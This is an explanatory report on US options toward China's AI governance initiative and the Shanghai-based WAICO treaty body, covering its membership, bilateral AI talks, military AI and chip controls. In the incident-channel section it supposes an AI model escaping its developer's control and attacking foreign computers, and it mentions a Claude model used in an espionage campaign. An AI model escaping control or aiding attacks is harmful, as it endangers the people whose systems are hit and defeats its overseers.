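# Should the US engage with China's Global AI Governance Initiative and the World AI Cooperation Organization?

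## What has China proposed, and what is WAICO?

The Global AI Governance Initiative is a non-binding statement of principles on how countries should govern artificial intelligence together. China's president, Xi Jinping, announced it in October 2023. The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. By August, 38 countries had signed, but the United States has not joined.

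People who disagree about whether the US should engage are often talking about different things, because "engagement" can mean at least five. The US could join WAICO, which means signing a treaty and accepting its obligations. It could send officials to observe without signing. It could negotiate with China outside WAICO, at the United Nations, where both are already members. It could hold bilateral government talks, such as the Super Intelligence Dialogue on the risks and benefits of advanced AI, which it agreed to in September 2026. Or it could leave the talks to scientists, scholars and former officials, in unofficial meetings that diplomats call Track II, where participants cannot commit their governments. These options have very different drawbacks. For example, the concern that US membership would give Beijing a diplomatic victory doesn't by itself count against closed-door talks between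 officials.

### The 2023 Initiative

Xi launched the Initiative at the Belt and Road Forum, the summit of China's overseas infrastructure programme, so his first audience came largely from developing countries. Beijing still uses the text, which it submitted to a UN commission on science and technology for development as its contribution to a panel in Geneva (China 2025). In the opening paragraphs China describes AI governance as a task common to all countries, gives development and security equal weight, and asks governments to build consensus through dialogue.

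The first proposals are familiar. AI should be people-centred and serve human welfare. Countries should set up risk-based testing and assessment, and manage systems by tier and category. Developers should make AI more explainable and keep it under human control. Other clauses cover privacy, non-discrimination and ethics review, and under another, all states, especially major ones, should be prudent with military AI.

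In the Global AI Governance Initiative, China calls on states that supply AI products and services abroad to "respect other countries' national sovereignty". *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) singles out this phrase as the doctrine behind WAICO. China also rejects the use of AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in another country's internal affairs and social order. It says all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, should have equal rights to develop and use AI. It opposes drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups to hold others back, as well as barriers created by technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures, by which it plainly means US export controls on chips, among other things. The Initiative also supports discussion within the UN framework of an international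 institution to govern AI, with more voice for developing countries.

At least half of this would be familiar to a European official. The EU's AI Act also sorts systems by risk, and most Western texts include human oversight, privacy and non-discrimination. The disagreement is over values and who judges them. The Council of Europe's AI treaty is based on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and in its preamble the signatories look to extend cooperation to other states that share those values. The Initiative lists democracy and freedom among humanity's common values, but it attaches no condition to them, and an equal right "whatever the social system" is nearly the opposite of a values test. On manipulation, Western governments mostly worry that AI-made falsehoods will corrupt elections and public debate, while the Initiative presents the state as the victim.

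The sovereignty clause calls for foreign AI suppliers to obey local law, which can include censorship law. Just Security's *The AI Action Plans* recounts that, within China, Beijing vets models for alignment with "core socialist values" before deployment and makes them refuse questions about Tiananmen Square. Still, it is ordinary for a small country that buys nearly all its AI from abroad to want foreign suppliers to follow its laws. European governments also talk of digital sovereignty, though ChinaTechNews.com's writers think they mostly mean control over infrastructure and data, not a right to be left alone by other governments. China has continued to press its own version in a position paper on cyber governance, which it released on 23 July 2026 and took to a UN meeting in New York. The paper asserts every country's right to choose its own path of technological development.

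### From principles to a treaty

The Initiative created no institution, and at first neither did the documents that followed it. The Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024) dates from July, the month of the city's annual World AI Conference. Much like the Initiative, it pairs the promotion of AI with safety, reliability, controllability and fairness. In September 2024 the foreign minister, Wang Yi, presented a capacity-building action plan at the UN in New York. Capacity-building here means help with training, computing power, models and infrastructure, so that a country can develop or use AI itself. This plan is probably the closest of the earlier texts to what Chinese officials now say WAICO is for.

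The Global AI Governance Action Plan followed on 26 July 2025, again at the Shanghai conference. The full text, published by Xinhua as *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), begins by calling AI an international public good. Much of the plan concerns using AI in manufacturing, health care and agriculture, and strengthening the open-source ecosystem through compatible products and an open flow of "non-sensitive technology resources". Its safety provisions cover testing and evaluation, emergency response, data security and traceability. Analysis in Just Security found these provisions vague. They call for "timely risk assessment" and tiered management, while an American plan of the same month specifies categories of risk and assigns them to agencies. The analysis also noted that the Chinese plan came from the conference and not directly from the government,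 and treated it more as a sign of where Chinese policy was heading than as a programme.

Li Qiang proposed WAICO at the opening of that same conference. According to English-language reports, he warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that he named Shanghai only as the preliminary choice for the headquarters, and that the audience included ministerial-level officials from more than 30 countries. On 1 November 2025, Xi presented the proposal at the leaders' meeting of APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum, in Gyeongju, South Korea, the first time he had done so at a multilateral summit. He wanted the organisation to supply public goods through cooperation on development strategies, governance rules and technological standards.

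That list matters to anyone deciding whether to join, because an organisation that writes technical standards is harder to ignore than one that runs training courses. Companies everywhere may end up following those standards.

By June 2026 the Chinese government was telling the press that it was speeding up preparations for WAICO. No country had formally announced that it would join before the signing, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), which draws on Reuters.

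### The founding agreement

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) briefly summarises the treaty. It describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, adheres to a "people-centered principle", and works by "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits", a stock phrase of Chinese diplomacy. WAICO aims to promote international cooperation and global governance on AI and to keep AI's development healthy, orderly, beneficial, safe and fair. Its seat is in Shanghai. It is independent in the sense that it is not a UN agency, although the Initiative had mentioned creating an institution through discussion inside the UN.

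According to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) by the RCC, a regional body of post-Soviet communications authorities, WAICO's main functions are harmonising technical standards, ensuring that different systems can work together, and supporting an open-source ecosystem. The RCC also includes wider access to AI technologies and services among the objectives. This is consistent with what Xi said at APEC, including on standards.

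Neither account covers the matters a government's lawyers would look up first: which organs WAICO has, whether each member has one vote, whether decisions need consensus, who pays and whether the host pays most, how many ratifications bring the agreement into force, and whether a non-member can have formal observer status. China's ratification decision, printed in 北京日报 (Beijing Daily) as *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026), is a single sentence that approves the agreement without reproducing any of its articles.

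There is some precedent for informal observers. The foreign ministry mentions representatives of other countries and of international organisations at the July 2026 signing ceremony, so attendance did not require a signature. The Shanghai government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) puts the number of countries and international organisations at the accompanying High-Level Meeting at about 80.

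For the US, the most important question about WAICO is whether any of its rules bind its members. The aims, as the ministry states them, are too general to require any specific action. Казаков (2026), in *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*, reported that Russia's prime minister, Mikhail Mishustin, had signed a decree accepting the agreement and that Russia's foreign ministry was to notify China's government, which suggests that China keeps the official record of who has joined. Under Russia's 1995 law on treaties, parliament must ratify an agreement that makes an international organisation's decisions legally binding on Russia. Because the government accepted this agreement by decree, its lawyers presumably found no such power in the text. This is an inference from procedure, and the articles themselves could show otherwise.

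### Members and operation

According to TNW, 12 of the 29 original signatories are Asian and 10 are African, and the others include Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela, Serbia, Belarus and Russia. The RCC lists Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan alongside Russia and Belarus. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) also names Pakistan, Indonesia, Ethiopia and Cameroon. Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan each sent a deputy prime minister, and a photograph in Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) shows Esther Dweck, Brazil's minister for management and innovation in public services, beside Wang Yi.

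A second group signed two weeks later. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports that Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed together in Liu's presence on 31 July. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) adds that Georgia and Tanzania signed the same day and Dominica the day before. These are eight of the nine countries that brought the total to 38, a figure ChinaTechNews.com took from the South China Morning Post in August. Chinese officials were still using that figure in November, and they count the later signatories as founding members too.

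The signatories are a sizeable group for a body that nobody had publicly promised to join before July. But they are a minority of the world's states, and less than half the number of countries and organisations that attended the High-Level Meeting in Shanghai. Many governments attended but have so far not signed the treaty.

Signing is only a first step for most treaties. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026, as Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports. China was the first of the 38 to do so, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). Russia issued its decree twelve days later.

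It is unclear how far WAICO is functioning, partly because Chinese officials describe it in two ways. Xi announced in July that the organisation had come into being, and ChinaTechNews.com reported that it was setting up a secretariat in Shanghai by August. Yet in November the foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, was still promising to bring about its "physical operation". That phrase comes from *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization, With 38 Founding Members* (Mchunu, 2026), a weak source because it is a blogger's account of the ministry's briefing, but EconoTimes also reported that WAICO was preparing to become fully operational. WAICO probably has an address and some staff but has not yet started its programmes. Guo said the work would focus on practical cooperation and on capacity-building in the Global South. His reported remarks do not mention standards, perhaps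 because the emphasis has changed since Xi's speech at APEC, or perhaps because Guo chose only the most appealing part of the work.

### China's case

The best evidence for China's position comes from the UN. In 2024 the Secretary-General's advisory body on AI counted which countries took part in seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries belonged to all of them, while 118, mostly in the Global South, belonged to none. These initiatives shape what counts as safe or responsible AI, and companies and regulators elsewhere inherit those definitions. If AI is going to change labour markets, schools and armies in all 118 countries, their governments can fairly complain about having no part in them.

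UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in Shanghai that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) prominently reports this remark and his description of WAICO as a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative. That description is friendly but does not amount to a UN endorsement. Xi called the organisation a major move to answer the call of the Global South, and CGTN (2026), China's international state broadcaster, had already linked it to closing the "digital and intelligent divide".

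The other half of the case is about access. A country without its own chip plants or AI laboratories buys access to the technology from foreign suppliers, who can raise the price or change the terms, and whose governments can order them to cut it off. In July, Xi said AI should be "a symphony of international cooperation" and not "a solo performance by a single country". China also has technology to share, since many of its best models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters and run them. ChinaTechNews.com, citing figures from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reports that users downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models three billion times in six months, while the 2026 totals for Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma were 227 million and 418 million. At a UN dialogue in Geneva, also in July, Beijing presented such low-cost models as a public good that could narrow the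 gap between rich and poor countries, according to TNW.

I doesn't follow from any of this that WAICO is the remedy.

The access argument is valid but limited. Nobody can withdraw a model that a ministry has already downloaded, but ministries did not need a treaty to download it. The argument about voice depends on how WAICO makes decisions. Togo and Laos would gain a say that they lack in most Western-led groups if each member has a vote and the secretariat answers to all of them, but they would gain much less if the host sets the agenda and provides the funding.

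The only concrete pledge with a number is Xi's offer of 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years. China Economic Review reports the offer, but ChinaTechNews.com describes it as not independently confirmed. Even if every place went to WAICO's 37 other members, each country would get about 27 a year.

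## What has the US done so far?

The Biden administration never had to decide whether to join WAICO, because Li Qiang proposed it six months after Joe Biden left office. Biden and Donald Trump both stayed out of the AI groups that China set up, but talked to Beijing directly. Biden's officials also endorsed general texts alongside China at summits and at the UN. Trump's officials reject most multilateral governance of AI and have relied on meetings between Trump and Xi Jinping.

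### Biden: general texts and one round of talks

In November 2023, two weeks after Xi announced the Initiative, the US and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration at a British summit on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models). The signatories, 28 countries and the EU, agreed that such models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm and promised to study the risks together. They did not commit to any tests or limits, which probably made it easier for the US and China to sign.

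Biden and Xi met in California later that month and agreed that their governments should talk about AI. Officials held one round of talks, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The American side wanted to discuss safety and risk management, and raised China's misuse of AI. The Chinese side objected to US restrictions on its technology industry. The White House called the exchange candid and constructive, but the two sides announced no agreement.

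The Geneva talks never had a second round, although both governments were still discussing one when Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, visited Beijing that August. Neither has fully explained why. The American election probably contributed, since Beijing had little reason to bargain with an administration that would soon leave office. The two sides also had different aims for the talks. The head of the Chinese foreign ministry's North America department led Beijing's delegation, which suggests that China saw the talks more as part of its general relationship with the US than as a technical exchange. China wanted to discuss chips, but the Biden administration considered chip controls non-negotiable.

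The US has found it easier to work with China at the UN. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted a US-led resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, with China among more than 120 co-sponsors. In July the US co-sponsored a Chinese-led resolution on capacity-building, which the Assembly also adopted. Neither resolution is binding, but co-sponsoring the second is the closest Washington has come to endorsing a major part of China's programme, and it did not require the US to join anything. When China and Zambia then launched a "group of friends" at the UN to promote capacity-building, the US did not join. It had just hosted the first meeting of its own group, a network of government AI safety institutes, in San Francisco, without China.

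### Trump: no global governance, and a coalition of suppliers

The Trump administration stopped signing the general texts. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, the US refused to endorse the final declaration, which China endorsed. In July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan with a section on countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies. In September, Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council that the US totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI. He wanted to rely instead on the independence and sovereignty of nations. China's Initiative also appeals to sovereignty, but in the sense that foreign suppliers should respect the rules of the countries they sell to.

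Kratsios objected to international control of AI in general, so his objection would apply even to a UN regulator with no Chinese leadership. It applies less clearly to WAICO if WAICO turns out to be an organisation that trains officials and cannot bind its members.

The administration has built a coalition around supply chains called Pax Silica, which it launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of AI models, semiconductors and critical minerals. About two dozen countries have joined, including Japan, South Korea and Australia, according to a Reuters report in the Taipei Times. Members get access to shared investment opportunities, and Washington encourages them to take up joint projects and export controls, but the commitments are non-binding. In June 2026, a wider group of 35 countries signed an even looser "AI Opportunity Statement", symbolically agreeing on a "common purpose" and "shared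 vision" with the US.

On 14 August, Reuters revealed a draft letter to these 35 from the State Department. In it, officials say that no country can belong both to Pax Silica and to "duplicative initiatives" at odds with it. They do not name China, but one official was more direct, telling Reuters anonymously that "you can't have it both ways". The immediate cause was Kazakhstan's decision to join both camps.

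The draft letter is good evidence of what some American officials wanted in August, but not of settled policy. The Next Web's *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* notes that Reuters could not establish when Washington would send it, or whether officials would change the wording first. The State Department would not comment on what it called "purportedly leaked internal documents". The letter's threat would also affect some countries more than others. A country with mines or chip plants might lose investment if Washington excluded it from Pax Silica, but a country that has signed only the Opportunity Statement has been promised very little that it could lose. The China analyst Rui Ma argued that the letter could hurt the US more than it helped, because the world would see the US restricting access while China promoted open technology. Reuters also reports that Beijing is considering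 limits on overseas access to some of China's leading models, which weakens that contrast.

### The turn to Beijing

While officials were building this coalition, Trump was negotiating with Xi. They have met three times in 2026. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that they expect to meet again in Miami in December.

The first meeting, in Beijing in May, produced little on AI. Trump told reporters that he and Xi had talked about "possibly working together for guardrails", and when they asked which ones, he answered "Standard guardrails that we talk about all the time", according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia's chips with Xi* (2026). The meeting came at an awkward time, a month after the White House had accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to distil American models, which means training a new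 model on the outputs of an existing one. Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) also points out that neither government can easily ask for restraint in AI-enabled hacking while both are testing what their own frontier models can do in an attack.

During Xi's state visit to Washington in September, the two governments went further, agreeing to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to open a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) quotes both official texts, which match closely except that the White House writes "Super Intelligence" where China's State Council writes "AI". The White House had announced that both leaders agreed to use Trump's preferred term. The difference is trivial in itself, but it is a reason to check American accounts of what China has accepted against Chinese ones.

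The incident channel is the more practical of the two agreements. If a model escaped its developer's control and attacked computers in the other country, officials there could mistake the accident for a deliberate strike. A quick warning might stop them from retaliating. Before the summit, the US proposed alerts for incidents that amount to national security threats, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). But the White House fact sheet does not define an incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that neither government has explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

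These details matter because a hotline only helps if someone has agreed beforehand to answer it. In February 2023, after the US shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined to take a call from his American counterpart.

Trump was unenthusiastic about the agreement. The day after the summit ended, he said of joint work with China, "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot", as *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) reports. Kratsios wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Xi had said nearly the opposite at the White House. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), he wanted the two countries to draw on each other's strengths and "not guard against each other". An exchange of warnings would fit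 both positions, but joint research or shared rules would not.

It is unclear whether the Dialogue has met since. In September both governments referred to the "next" exchange, so they seem to have counted the talks held just before the summit as one. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, calls those talks the first US-China AI dialogue, which can only be true of Trump's presidency, given the earlier talks in Geneva. The next exchange was due in November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told an audience in New York on November 10 that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the Dialogue and that the two sides would share methods for testing advanced models. EconoTimes still described the exchange as due on the 17th. The official Chinese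 account of the Shenzhen meeting, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions no such exchange, and neither does Reuters' report of what Bessent said on his return.

In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said that the US opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, while Xi asked for coordination on safety risks. The Chinese foreign ministry's account included no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

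Some headlines nevertheless announced an agreement on "minimum guardrails". The phrase comes from Trump's NBC interview, as relayed by BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). BigGo Finance is a financial news site and a weak source for a diplomatic agreement. In its account, Trump says only that "we think it's good to have at least minimum guardrails" and that he and Xi "didn't get into the definition". Xinhua's readout includes no such statement, so the two leaders seem, at most, to have shared an opinion rather than reached an agreement.

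Biden sent diplomats and White House technology officials to Geneva to discuss only AI. Under Trump, Bessent has led work on the incident channel while also handling trade with China. In September, American and Chinese teams discussed AI alongside their trade consultations. This gives AI the attention of people close to both leaders, which it lacked in the Geneva talks. Linking AI to trade also means a dispute over tariffs or rare earths could stop the safety talks.

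### What talks have yielded on military AI

The US and China have discussed military AI in several forums since 2023. The main multilateral one is REAIM, a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain. The US also wrote the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. States that endorse it agree to keep military AI within international law, test systems properly and be able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, but China had not.

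| Text | US | China |
|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| US Political Declaration, 2023 | Author | Did not endorse |
| REAIM blueprint, Seoul, September 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| Biden-Xi statement on nuclear weapons, Lima, November 2024 | Agreed | Agreed |
| REAIM declaration, A Coruña, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
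| Understanding on military decisions, Shenzhen, November 2026 | Announced by Bessent | Not in Xinhua's readout |

None of these texts is legally binding. China dropped out of the multilateral ones as they became more detailed between 2023 and 2024. By 2026 the US had dropped out too. Reuters reported from A Coruña, Spain, that only 35 of the 85 countries present signed.

The bilateral record is better on one point. In Lima, on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included the statement in their official accounts. Two months earlier, at a meeting of some 90 delegations, China would not endorse the Seoul blueprint, which contained much the same principle. Beijing may have objected to other parts of the blueprint, or to joining a text it had not drafted.

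The Lima statement included no way to verify compliance, and the US had already made the same commitment with Britain and France in 2022, so the US gave up nothing. The statement did not cover AI in early warning or targeting, where a faulty system could mislead the people who make the final decision. Still, Xi's public commitment makes it harder for Chinese officers to propose automating a nuclear launch.

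After Shenzhen, Bessent described a broader agreement. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, he says the leaders agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. If China confirmed this, it would be the largest result so far. But elsewhere in the same interview, Bessent spoke only of "major" military actions, and of no major operation starting "without a human being involved". A commander who orders an operation and then lets drones pick their own targets would comply with this narrower version but not the broader one.

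Neither military has accepted the broader version in its own rules. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not mean that a person must approve each strike. China has said since 2018 that it favours a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but its narrow definition covers only weapons that, among other conditions, nobody can stop once they have started. Xinhua reports only that Xi wanted AI to remain "always" under human control, and does not mention the military. The 2024 sentence on nuclear weapons remains the firmer result until Beijing publishes something closer to Bessent's wording.

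### Export controls alongside the talks

The US kept tightening its chip controls while it held talks with China. The Biden administration first restricted advanced chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022. It tightened the rules in October 2023, a month before Biden and Xi met in California, and again in December 2024, about two weeks after they met in Lima. National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan called the approach "a small yard and high fence", meaning strict controls on a few technologies, which the US would not loosen in exchange for cooperation on other issues.

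Trump has been more willing to trade. In December 2025 he announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful chip though not its best, to approved Chinese customers, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government. The chip came up again in Beijing in May. Congress, however, was moving toward tighter controls. Fudan University notes that the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the MATCH Act, a bill to align allied controls on chipmaking equipment with American ones. Bessent said in November that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and that Chinese firms had ordered few.

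On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department took steps to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips rented in data centres abroad, AsiaOne reports. The earlier rules mostly governed where a chip went, so a Chinese lab could rent Nvidia chips in a third country without importing any.

The meeting went ahead anyway, so China evidently does not require an end to the controls before it will talk, at least for now. But the controls probably limit what the talks can cover. In useful exchanges on testing, each side would show the other how its best models fail, but a Chinese lab has reason to hide its progress from a government that is trying to slow it down.

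Beijing objects to the controls on principle. In the Initiative, it opposes "technological monopolies", and Chinese diplomats say the chip rules are meant to keep others poor and dependent. The US answers that advanced chips are used to train models that can plan cyberattacks or support an army, and that no government should sell such chips to a rival. Bessent argues that the American lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers already use.

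The security argument has some support, though mostly from interested parties. The American AI company Anthropic, which competes with Chinese labs, argued in May that developers still need advanced chips to train frontier models, as Fudan University notes. Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in making its own chips. If both are right, the controls on chip sales slow Chinese frontier models, including any with military uses. But the controls don't protect against some of the other threats that American officials cite. In November 2025, Anthropic accused Beijing of using Claude, an American model, to automate parts of an espionage campaign, which the controls would not have prevented.

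American officials' words and actions also partly support China's charge. Sullivan said in 2022 that the US must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies, and Trump says much the same more bluntly. The US government also takes a quarter of the revenue from H200 sales, so it is plainly weighing money as well as security. But "monopoly" is a poor description of a market in which Chinese companies give away some of the world's most downloaded models. China also has a near-monopoly on several critical minerals, which it has used to retaliate in the tariff war.

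The charge was most persuasive when the controls covered countries that threatened no one. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped exports of advanced AI chips to most of the world, to stop China from obtaining them through third countries. Trump's Commerce Department withdrew the rule that May, before companies had to comply. By then, governments in Africa, Latin America and much of Asia had learned that Washington could ration their computing power over a dispute they had no part in. Li Qiang proposed WAICO two months after the withdrawal.

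## What is the case against engaging, and does the evidence support it?

American opponents of engagement make three main claims: that China uses its AI initiatives to spread its political rules abroad, that the initiatives are winning over the Global South, and that American participation would give them legitimacy and get nothing in return. Each claim needs to be tested separately. Someone who fears the spread of Chinese rules could also conclude that the US should take part, so that China doesn't write the rules alone.

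### How Chinese rules could spread

*China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the mechanism. Wong and Fedasiuk both work at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, and Fedasiuk used to advise the State Department on China. They describe three routes.

One argument against engaging concerns the bodies that write international technical standards. By the Chinese government's count, China filed 505 proposals in 2025 with the two main ones, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. Companies that help write a standard can benefit because they have less to redesign if their products already follow it. But a proposal only becomes a standard if other members accept it, and China may be inflating its numbers. American experts also already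 sit in both bodies, and their place there doesn't depend on US policy toward WAICO.

China also works through regional agreements. In September 2025 it and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) agreed to set up an AI safety network and to draft a joint plan modelled on China's domestic strategy for spreading AI through the economy. China has also announced joint AI standards with Laos and Cambodia, and is promoting translations of its technical standards as a reference for ASEAN. A ministry with few engineers may well prefer adopting existing standards to writing its own.

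Wong and Fedasiuk think the third route, infrastructure, matters most. Since 2017 Chinese firms have invested in or won contracts for more than $22 billion of digital infrastructure in 106 countries. If Huawei equipped a government's data centre and Chinese consultants advise one of its ministries, Chinese-style rules are the convenient choice, and those rules then favour further Chinese products.

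Their main example of such a rule is TC260-003, a Chinese security requirement for generative AI. Before using a source of training data, a developer must sample 4,000 items from it. If more than 200 of them (5%) contain "illegal and negative" information, a category that includes politically inconvenient material, the developer must reject the whole source.

Suppose a lab wants to train on a foreign newspaper's archive. If 4% of the articles break the rule, a random sample will contain about 160 of them, and the archive will almost certainly pass. If 6% do, the sample will contain about 240, and the archive will fail more than 99 times in 100. The lab then can't use the other 94% of the articles either. A newspaper that mentions the Tiananmen killings once a year would pass, but one that regularly covers Chinese dissidents might not.

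If other countries copied this rule, an American company could build a separate model for each market, leave those markets to Chinese competitors, or comply and face criticism at home. Chinese companies would not face this choice because they already comply. Google faced a similar choice in China, where it launched a self-censored search engine in 2006, withdrew in 2010, and dropped a plan to return after its employees protested in 2018.

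However, Wong and Fedasiuk do not name any country that has copied TC260-003 or say what the joint standards with Laos and Cambodia cover. Their account of the harm to American companies is a forecast.

Nothing like TC260-003 appears in WAICO's published terms either. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, summarises the treaty article by article and mentions no requirements on training data, content filters or registers of algorithms. WAICO deals only with civilian AI. One of its functions, though, is to "align and coordinate" members' governance rules and technical standards, which could help spread Chinese rules. China could not get them adopted alone, because members decide by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds vote. But it might find support among other signatories, including Russia, Belarus, Cuba, Iran and Vietnam, which all censor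 heavily at home.

It is less clear that such a decision would bind anyone. Magliveras thinks WAICO could issue binding principles without a new treaty, but he cites no article that gives it this power. Russia accepted the agreement by simple decree, which suggests that its lawyers found no such article.

The best evidence that Chinese political controls spread abroad comes from Chinese models. *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* (Wang, 2026) describes a Ugandan chatbot built by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen-3 to work in a local language. The China Media Project, a research group, found that the chatbot repeated Beijing's preferred account of China and softened criticism of Uganda's government. These controls reached Uganda through a downloaded model, even though Uganda is not among the 37 WAICO signatories listed in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils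 WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy.

Developers can remove some of these controls, but sources disagree about how many. Wong and Fedasiuk say the political content stays in a model's weights after researchers strip out the basic filters. *The US-China AI war heats up* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion piece, cites European researchers who removed DeepSeek's censorship and found that the model then answered freely on every topic Beijing had suppressed. Wang says some companies tried to remove the bias and failed, while others didn't try. A skilled team can probably remove the controls, but a contractor for a small ministry may never try.

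The US has a better record than China on free expression. *China's AI Governance Ambitions and Their Implications for Free Expression* (Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama, 2025) reports a comparison of AI speech policies in China, the US, the EU, Brazil, South Korea and India that ranked the US first and China last. The paper also criticises American state laws against political deepfakes and Trump's order against "woke AI" in federal purchasing. The US also wants to export its own values through AI. In May, Bessent told Reuters that the US would put "U.S. values" into AI models and "roll those out to the world", according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026).

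Those who worry most about Chinese rules do not recommend staying away. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama want democracies to offer an alternative based on free expression. Wong and Fedasiuk criticise the Trump administration for treating multilateral standards bodies as an obstacle instead of contesting them, and they advise against working only with like-minded partners. They wrote two months before the WAICO treaty and do not discuss the organisation. Their argument supports sending more Americans to standards meetings and the UN, but it doesn't show that the US should join a body in Shanghai. They want Washington to build on the approaches of Japan, Singapore, Britain, Canada and India, none of which is on SESEC's list.

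### Who signed and what they wanted

A week after the signing ceremony, the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, hosted a private dialogue among AI policy specialists. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises the discussion without naming the speakers. Some of them called WAICO "more of an optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments, with no Western and few African participants.

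The list of founders contradicts the remark about Africa. SESEC names ten African founders: Algeria, Cameroon, Congo-Brazzaville, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa and Zambia. IT Edge News' *TICON Africa Backs Global AI Cooperation Body* also lists ten, but has the Democratic Republic of Congo instead of Congo-Brazzaville. African countries made up more than a third of the founders, and three more signed eight days after the dialogue.

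| Region, as SESEC groups them | Founders | Signed later | Examples not on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia, including Russia | 13 | 3 | India, Japan, Singapore, Saudi Arabia |
| Africa | 10 | 3 | Nigeria, Egypt, Ghana, Rwanda |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | 1 | Mexico, Argentina, Chile |
| Europe | 2 | 1 | Every EU member, Britain |

Still, about three-quarters of African states are missing, including Nigeria and Egypt, two of the largest. India's absence is a bigger gap for an organisation that hopes to represent the developing world. A Chinese science-exchange centre cited by SESEC estimates that the 37 countries have nearly half the world's population and territory, but China accounts for much of that.

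The speakers had a better case on optics. Fudan University reports that of the eight countries that signed at the end of July, only Brunei and Togo sent ministers, and the other six had diplomats from their Beijing embassies sign. The agreement also takes effect after only three ratifications. Magliveras warns that if few other countries follow, WAICO could become little more than a bilateral arrangement.

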